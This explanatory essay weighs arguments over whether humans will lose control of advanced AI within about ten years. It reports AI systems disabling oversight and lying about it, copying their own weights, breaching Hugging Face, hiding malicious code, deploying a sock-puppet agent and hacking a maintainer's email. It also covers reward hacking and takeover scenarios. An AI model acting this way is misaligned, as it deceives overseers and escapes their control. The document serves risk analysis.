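# Will humans lose control of advanced AI within about ten years? The arguments for and against

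## What losing control means and what the ten-year claim assumes

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, told The Economist in the interview *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten. A number of AI researchers and company leaders share his expectation, and some think the danger is only a few years away. Others think that AI will spread too slowly for humans to lose control that soon, that people can keep it under control, or that nobody can forecast this. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how fast AI is improving, and partly about words, because people use "losing control" for anything from a deleted database to human extinction.

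When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time, he answered, "I think it is unlikely." Taken literally, that is a denial, but there is little doubt he meant that humans are unlikely to be in control. He went straight on to compare people's position with that of chimpanzees, and The Economist titled the video with the claim that humans will no longer be in control. He also called "an age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, so he expects people to live very well in a world that they do not run. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the magazine's journalists remarked that this cheerfulness suits a man whose companies build the AI and the robots, which is a reason to judge the claim on its merits rather than on his authority. Stated carefully, the ten-year claim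 is that humans will probably no longer control advanced AI by about 2036.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a looser one will tend to produce an earlier forecast. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Musk refers instead to the sum of human intelligence, which matches neither term and which nobody knows how to measure. He seems to mean something close to superintelligence, since he added that AI would do everything better than humans "apart from being human perhaps".

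Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that does otherwise is misaligned. This is different from making mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, has a simple example. Researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin in a video game, and during training the coin always appeared in the same spot. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to play competently and had learned the wrong objective. More skill does not cure a fault of this kind. Experts on a United Nations panel, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reproduces, argued that better planning can make it worse, because the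 system then pursues the bad objective more effectively. ("Goal" and "objective" here describe how a system behaves. They imply nothing about feelings or experience.)

The 2025 review defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour. Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Some official definitions leave out that last condition. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similarly describes humans as unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. On a broad reading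 of these definitions, any system that cheats on a test is already out of control, which makes the ten-year claim true but uninteresting. The claim is worth arguing about in the stricter sense, where people have no clear way to regain control.

### Degrees of loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to work out how bad the events people call loss of control would be. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They ranked these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and used the rankings to define three degrees of loss of control.

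Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for an event that causes some harm but is easy to contain, and they do not count it as loss of control. Their example is a coding system that wiped a business's entire live database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They set the minimum damage for loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

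"Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of the computers that run critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four are "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and all four end in human extinction.

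The scheme is good at separating a deleted database from a disaster, but it has two weaknesses for judging the ten-year claim. First, Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. Because the literature lacked detail, they put the same dollar figure on both axes, so their graph has only one dimension. The more serious weakness is that economic damage measures harm but not who is in charge. Stix and colleagues left out good outcomes, as well as human disempowerment, which they considered too uncertain to put a dollar figure on. Their graph would therefore not include a comfortable world in which AI made every important decision, which is roughly what Musk predicts. They also concede that loss of control can happen gradually. A claim with a date attached is then hard to judge, because people may struggle to pinpoint when control was lost.

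### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and nobody can stop them. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no practical way to take them back. The 2025 review made nearly the same distinction, between "active" and "passive" loss of control. It said passive loss could happen if systems decide too quickly or too opaquely for anyone to check them, or if people trust them and stop checking, while competitors who delegate more pull ahead of those who delegate less. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control to include both kinds.

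In a case between these two, someone might deliberately release a capable system with instructions to resist everyone, including its owner. The 2025 review found little evidence about how many people would want to do this, and little work on stopping them.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily cause human extinction. AI systems could take over and leave people alive, or people could slowly lose their influence without anyone dying as a result. Loss of control might not even be catastrophic. The 2025 review compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe without losing control of it, for instance with a biological weapon, while the AI did exactly as they told it.

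Public discussion often mixes these up. In the Musk interview, a question about killer robots wiping out humanity came less than a minute after the question about control, with no sign that the subject had changed. The day after Musk recorded it, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and MyJoyOnline, in an article covering both stories, wrote that OpenAI had lost control of them. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, in an interview The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). These speakers could all be right, but a reader who thought they were describing the same event would badly misjudge how close it is.

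### What the expert reviews concluded

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose two editions are the nearest thing to an official scientific judgement. The January 2025 edition reported agreement that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control, but experts were divided about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The report judged that AI probably would not gain abilities sufficient for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case it could not rule this out. Much of the ten-year dispute is about whether progress will be that fast.

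A year later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. Experts were still divided. The definition of loss of control was now slightly broader, covering cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as those in which it is impossible. The 2025 edition had named two requirements, sufficient abilities and their use against human control. The 2026 edition treated a third as equally important, a deployment environment that gives the system enough access and permissions to do damage.

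The larger change was in the evidence. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models now regularly recognised test questions as tests, which makes test results harder to trust. In at least one study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been purely theoretical until that year. But agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues thought a real loss of control would require several such abilities working together over long periods in the real world, which they judged beyond the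 systems they had reviewed.

They stopped collecting evidence before December 2025, and the passages on what agents cannot do have become outdated the fastest. They said agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By July 2026, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’*, the UN panel expected agents to soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, and it found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions.

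Then agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system outside the laboratory. The 2026 review lists the same three factors in almost the same words. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. People stopped the agents, so the incident was not loss of control in the strict sense. It bears more on whether AI systems will act against their developers' wishes than on whether they would overcome human efforts to stop them.

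### Four premises

None of these bodies gave a year. Individuals who do give one often give it for AGI or superintelligence, and listeners then mistake it for the year in which control ends. Superintelligence could arrive without people losing control, because the system might do what they ask or safeguards might hold. The 2025 review states explicitly that predictions about ability are not enough by themselves, and that the ability AI needs to escape control rises as oversight improves. People could also lose control well before superintelligence arrives, since they can delegate too much to AI without being outwitted by it. Musk left about five years between his two dates, though he did not explain what would happen in that time.

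To get from rapid progress to the ten-year claim, at least in its takeover form, one needs four things to be true by about 2036:

1. AI surpasses people in the abilities that give power, such as planning, persuasion, research and breaking into computers.
2. That lead lets AI prevail against human opposition.
3. AI acts against human wishes, or people hand over the decisions.
4. Nobody prevents this in time.

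The word "probably" in the claim also sets a high bar. If each of the four premises is equally likely, given that the ones before it hold, each must be about 84% likely for the overall probability to reach even odds (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). At 80% each, the overall probability is only 41%.

This arithmetic can mislead because it describes a single path, while the third premise includes both a takeover by AI and a willing handover by people. In a willing handover, AI has no opposition to overcome, so the second premise isn't needed. The chances of separate paths add up. For example, someone who gave a 30% chance to a takeover and another 30% to a handover without one would think each path unlikely but still accept the ten-year claim. Even a very good argument against takeover is therefore not enough to refute the claim.

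The main positions differ over these premises. Those who expect a takeover accept all four, and think that AI will act against human wishes. Those who expect gradual disempowerment think that people will hand over the decisions, so they do not need the premise that AI prevails in a conflict. Researchers who expect AI to spread slowly mainly deny that a lead in ability will give AI the power to prevail within ten years, and they also doubt that important institutions will delegate so much so soon. Sceptics about AI speeding up its own development dispute the first premise, or at least its date. Those who believe that very capable AI can stay under human control reject the premise that nobody will prevent the loss, and many also doubt that AI will act against human wishes in any sustained way. Others dispute no particular premise but object to the word "probably", because they think nobody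 knows enough to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives them some support, describing the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

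## The case that AI systems could take control within ten years

People who expect a takeover have to defend all four premises, and Paul Christiano has made the fullest recent attempt. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's directors. Two months later he set out his case in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI.

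His main claim, in the transcript Christiano and Wiblin published, is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though his definition does not require it.

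"High risk" is a weaker claim than "probably". Christiano says that he has no model that could produce a number. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%, and he hopes for much better because he expects some caution. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the three-year risk at 15%. His claim therefore covers a shorter period than the ten-year claim but is also weaker, and either could be true without the other. His most quoted line, that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, is also weaker than "probably". Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths there, so the line would be true if the lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident were not much above that.

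When he joined the board, he published a shorter version of the argument. Companies may soon automate AI research, which could lead to superintelligence within months. They also train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control. If companies build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. The lectures include the steps that this version omits.

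### From high scores to hidden cheating

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program grades the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The developers' intentions affect this process only through the grade. If a model gets the same grade by exploiting a fault in the test, training strengthens that behaviour too. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton making the same point, that a system that produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals they intended.

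Graders can penalize the cheating they catch, but a model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by hiding the cheating better. A grader who misses the cheating rewards both equally. Christiano says models sometimes do learn to cheat more cleverly. The problem should get worse as models take on work that people cannot easily check. He told BetaKit and other reporters in October that RLHF is very hard to scale and will probably break down at some point. Hinton compares the task to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

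Developers have seen models both cheat on tests and hide it, so this is the best-supported part of the case. But that behavior doesn't show a tendency to take over anything beyond the test, so it establishes much less than Christiano's argument requires.

### How the conflict could grow

Christiano tries to close that gap by pointing to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

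A small example of the first comes from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Field reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and encountered the project's maintainer. The agent hid the evidence of what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

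It is harder to explain why an AI would try to take control. Christiano argues that an agent trained to get high scores does well by controlling whatever assigns the scores, but keeps that advantage only as long as nobody corrects them, so anyone who could correct them is an obstacle. Such an agent would do better if people were distracted and their systems for monitoring it were compromised. He asked his audience to imagine the July failure with the AI of 2028. *Експерт от OpenAI*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gives a version in which AI takes control of one company, spreads through the internet into other organisations, and wins people over to its side as it grows.

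Many people who accept everything up to this point will doubt the snowballing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the logic sound but calls this step a key crux, and he lists several ways it could fail to happen. The AI might get its high score and have no further use for control. It might hold back because a takeover is risky, or people might notice in time. Each of these seems plausible for any one incident, but together they would have to prevent escalation in every incident. Christiano expects a world with billions of agents, in which one group that escalates and goes unnoticed for long enough could do the damage. However, people could also use many of those agents to catch the group. The argument shows that escalation is possible but gives little indication of how often it would happen.

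### Why people might fail to stop it

In the second lecture, Christiano considered whether AI would win. He said that if the trend since 2018 continues, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He thinks such systems would have the advantage in four areas: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Current systems already carry out complex hacking attacks, but he is mostly extrapolating in the other three areas. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his answer to the objection that software has no experience of the physical world: even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of matching.

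He gives several reasons why switching the systems off might not be simple. One is that people would have to agree to do it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If the government then tried something drastic, an ordinary person could not tell whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was misusing the AI. This part of the argument doesn't depend on new technology, since people already disagree about who is to blame in a crisis.

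Competition is another reason. In BetaKit (2026), he says that giving up AI while rivals keep using it is also risky. A company that stopped because its newest model looked dangerous would still have the model, and he doubts that the leading companies could keep a foreign state from stealing it. That state would then be as advanced as the company and probably less careful, which would make stopping harder for everyone. He says one of the most likely routes to a very bad outcome is that the United States wants to stop after an adversary already has the technology.

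He also doubts that people would react in time. AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and models that recognise a test can behave well during it. He concludes that developers should slow down now, while it is still fairly easy, because "our brakes" may already be too weak to work later. By slowing down he means not training bigger and smarter models until security and oversight improve, rather than giving up AI.

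### Why three years and not ten

Christiano's timelines have changed considerably. When Patel first interviewed him in 2023, in another episode titled *Paul Christiano*, Patel described them as relatively modest, with less than an even chance by 2040. Christiano now says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

Several recent results shifted his view further. He told the audience that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had. He also cited a test from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that consists of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and he put the figure now at around 40%. Researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, then spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data, and their findings are consistent with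 the pace of AI progress having doubled over the last six to 12 months. Within two months he raised his odds of a sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he said the data deserve little confidence.

He accepts that the current pace cannot last for ever, but says there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown within the next four years. At double the old pace, those four years would bring as much progress as the eight since 2018, in which AI went from programs that could barely write a paragraph to the systems that did the mathematics in October.

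Automated research would shorten the time again. Christiano thinks that if AI systems do the research that improves AI, ten years' worth of progress could happen in one. This explains most of the move from ten years to three. Someone who thought that dangerous AI was ten years of ordinary progress away can now expect it in two or three, without changing their mind about how much progress it takes. Christiano says that much of the risk lies further out, but he sees some even in the next six to 12 months, almost entirely because the acceleration may already have begun.

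The evidence for that is thinner than the evidence of fast progress in general. A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, but testing an idea in machine learning usually requires an experiment on expensive hardware. Christiano concedes that the field is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but says it attracts far more money and attention. METR could not publish the private data behind its finding, so outsiders cannot check the most relevant measurement. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic, said the report was what one would have expected anyway.

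### Yudkowsky and Soares on instilling goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a far more confident conclusion and care much less about the date. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if any company or country built it with methods like today's.

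Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of weights until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those weights what it will aim for in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but instead of giving them that aim, it gave them tastes, such as a liking for sweet food, that served the purpose in the surroundings where they evolved. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without the calories. In the same way, a superintelligence could end up with aims that matched its developers' wishes during training but not afterwards.

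An AI system would not have to hate people to take control from them. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, and people use resources and might try to switch it off. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, adds that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest.

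Yudkowsky also thinks that people will get only one chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could try again after a failure with a system strong enough to defeat humanity. In his TED talk, he said it was asking a lot to get an unprecedented problem right "on the first critical try" (*a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*).

Developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect and correct their results, which weakens the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that developers can correct only the problems they see, and that a capable system has reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. This reply is stronger now that models often recognise when they are being tested. Still, it supports the claim that alignment is hard much better than the claim that alignment will certainly fail.

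This argument depends most on the third premise, that AI acts against human wishes. The second, that AI would then prevail, is presented as close to obvious. Christiano also puts most of his weight on the third premise, but he is more specific about what the systems would be after (high scores) and can cite incidents. His three-year date comes from the first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about the timing of that premise, and in their book they treat the outcome as much easier to predict than the year, so the ten-year figure has to come from another source. Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

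### AI 2027 and its sequence of milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the next few years. He and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, presented it as a month-by-month model in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. The group first estimated when AI would code better than the best engineers, then do AI research better than the best researchers, and then reach superintelligence. In their model, AI at each milestone speeds up the research that leads to the next.

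In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. Soon afterwards, OpenBrain has a model that writes code better than any human, and it uses a very large number of copies to build a better AI researcher, Agent-4. By September 2027, Agent-4 does most of the research, and the staff can barely follow its work. They find signs that it is misaligned and has been lying to them. Someone leaks this to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

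The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The successor wins the trust of the government and the military, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, oversees a huge build-up of robots, and around 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The company solves alignment well enough to stay ahead, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

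*AI 2027* relies most on the first premise, which it turns into a series of dated milestones, and on the fourth, because stopping would risk losing the race with China. A delay at an early milestone would push back all the later ones. The group now gives a much wider range, estimating that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The scenario is less helpful on the third premise, because Agent-4's misalignment illustrates what its authors think is likely without adding evidence for it.

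### Disagreements among those who expect a takeover

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of social media posts. CBS News reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence. His complaint was about the companies' behavior, so it bears mostly on the fourth premise, that nobody will prevent the loss in time. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote in a related post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board because he believed he could reduce the risk from there. People with similar fears disagreed about whether anyone can make these companies safer from the inside.

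Those who think AI could take control also disagree about how soon it could happen. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestrained race would probably end in loss of control "in the next few decades", so his prediction could be right even if the ten-year claim is wrong.

They also disagree about warning signs. Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year or two progress will look risky enough for developers themselves to want to slow down. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, expect no slowdown until people die. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagined a month-long power cut that kills two million people, after which the American and Chinese leaders would negotiate directly. Both views assume that people will still be able to respond after the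 first disaster, which Yudkowsky doubts.

Yudkowsky wants an international ban on large training runs, with extreme measures to enforce it, and said a proposed six-month moratorium would be too short to close the gap. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty with China a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and he says nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped. Christiano would settle for a slowdown that allows time for better security and oversight. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and his remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's group regards that hope as the industry's central mistake. It says the companies have convinced themselves that they can work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly", and so have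 nothing close to an adequate plan.

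## The case that people could hand over control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI companies work out how to control superintelligence and every system does what its owner asks. In this account, companies, governments and ordinary users give up control themselves through many small decisions that each seem sensible, without any AI having to plot or rebel.

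### Why institutions serve people at present

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the less visible fact that none of these systems can run without human work and cooperation.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms pay people because they need their work, and they have to make what people want in order to sell to them. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over single tasks and left people the more complicated ones, but AI could take over those as well.

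Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position. David Duvenaud, a co-author who once led a team at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". The oil comparison is only suggestive, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so good institutions may outlast some of the pressures that produced them. (Norway does still need its people's work.)

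The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange material with each other would make ideas less dependent on people, so harmful ones could last longer.

These systems may not correct one another. The state could, for example, tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. That would address the economic problem but weaken people's influence over the government. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

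### Why people would delegate so much

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, sets out the basic reasoning in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people give it most decisions where competence matters. It can also gain control of other decisions by manipulating situations. Humans then no longer control the future, which turns out badly by their values. Even if AI doesn't think better than people, being cheaper or faster might be enough. The manipulation step belongs to the takeover case, and the argument works without it.

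Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand over control. They expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and they expect the same between states. But oversight puts a firm at a disadvantage only if it costs more than the mistakes it catches, and a law can make every firm in a country bear that cost. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries compete too, so a country that gives up the gains from less oversight may end up weaker than one that takes them. Their argument therefore depends heavily on countries failing to reach an agreement.

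In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, AI Impacts adds that people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If AI makes events move fast enough, human choices have almost no effect on them. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, AI can cut the time between finding a military target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds, even when a person makes the final decision. AI Impacts notes that AI would also detect dangers faster. This may well keep people safer, but it does little to keep them in control, because AI would do the detecting and much of the responding.

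The first half of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* explains why a handover might go badly. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. But a police force can lower reported crime without preventing any, and an investor can grow richer on paper without controlling more resources. As such methods outstrip human reasoning, society ends up pursuing measurable targets instead of what people wanted. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI pursue people's real intentions. He thought then that failure would probably not be a sudden takeover by one powerful system, though his recent three-year warning is much closer to that picture.

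### A company that stops checking

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a hammer manufacturer able to buy robots and AI agents that outperform its staff. Some invented numbers for its purchasing department illustrate how it could hand over control.

Suppose a company's AI proposes 1,000 purchases a week, and a person spends 15 minutes checking each one. That takes 250 hours a week, the work of just over six full-time staff. Two years later, AI agents adjust orders all day and make 10,000 decisions a week, so the same staff can check only one in ten. A rival checks none and charges less, so the company cuts its checks to one in a hundred, which takes one person 25 hours a week. The experienced buyers leave, and nobody trains new ones for a job with no future. By the fifth year the suppliers use AI too, and a manager chooses from three options the system has prepared.

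Suppose a company has handed its purchasing to an AI and let its human buyers go. Its manager has the authority to switch the AI off at any time, but the company could not order steel the next morning. The company was still in control when it checked one in ten of the AI's decisions, since auditors also work from samples. Even when it checked one in a hundred, it could have rehired its buyers and accepted a bad year. It lost control when going back would have cost more than it could survive, and probably nobody noticed when that happened.

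A single company in this position matters little, because it can go bankrupt while the world carries on. For humanity to lose control, the governments that could order every company to resume checking would have to be equally dependent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for survivors to be permanently disempowered: they have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to restore it. Living standards don't show whether either condition is met. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities.

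### Whether anyone could tell

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says there may be no clear moment when people lose control. He describes three ways for AI to erode human decision-making. He calls the most subtle one "agenda control", in which people still choose but AI shapes which options they see. He would watch how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles.

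Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model part of this mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They call a group "decisive" if its agreement is enough to settle a choice, then track how small the smallest decisive groups are and how many of their members are human. In the hammer company, the smallest decisive group might shrink from the manager and the system to just the system. In the model's end state, a single smallest decisive group settles every choice.

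A manager who approves everything she sees would still count as a member of the group. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers cases they should reject and checking whether they do. The post also warns against relying on adoption figures, since a person who has AI write all their code may have gained power by doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, unsupervised AI spending, and the complexity of new laws. An organisation that tried to take its decisions back and failed would be stronger evidence of lost control than any of these measures. Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing whether organisations could still restore human decision-making before such a failure happens.

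By 2026 nobody had measured a handover in this sense. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April that no widely accepted metrics existed, and Duvenaud had said his colleagues were still trying to make a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". The largest relevant study is of individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

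In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users rated these cases higher than average, but according to Anthropic's summary, they tended to give low ratings when they seemed to have acted on the advice. So some people willingly hand over decisions and later regret it, which is consistent with the argument. But a person who lets Claude write their love letters can stop, and the study cannot show whether a ministry that relied on AI could stop too.

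### Objections and replies

People already use software that is far better than they are at arithmetic or chess, and it has not taken power from them. AI Impacts lists this as the key counterargument to its argument from inferiority. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator needs someone who knows what to calculate, whereas AI increasingly does that part too. That is a good reply if AI can do nearly everything. Until then, experience with ordinary software is a reasonable guide.

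People can check an AI's work less without losing control of it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer steps individually but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. They can do this because they still understand the work.

The objection that people can always take back what they delegate also depends mainly on that understanding. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* describes a warning from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that approval becomes routine and that people who rarely do the work lose the skill to step in. Christiano added on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually have no alternative to the AI systems, and that the systems could stop anyone who tried to remove them. The last of these reasons relies on the takeover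 case. The others describe a problem that builds up slowly and that organisations could reduce by practising without AI, if they were willing to pay for it.

Owners and voters would also keep their legal authority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may vanish but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to cooperate. The notes therefore predict extreme concentration of power among humans. If alignment is solved, they put the disempowerment of everyone at about a tenth as likely as either this concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

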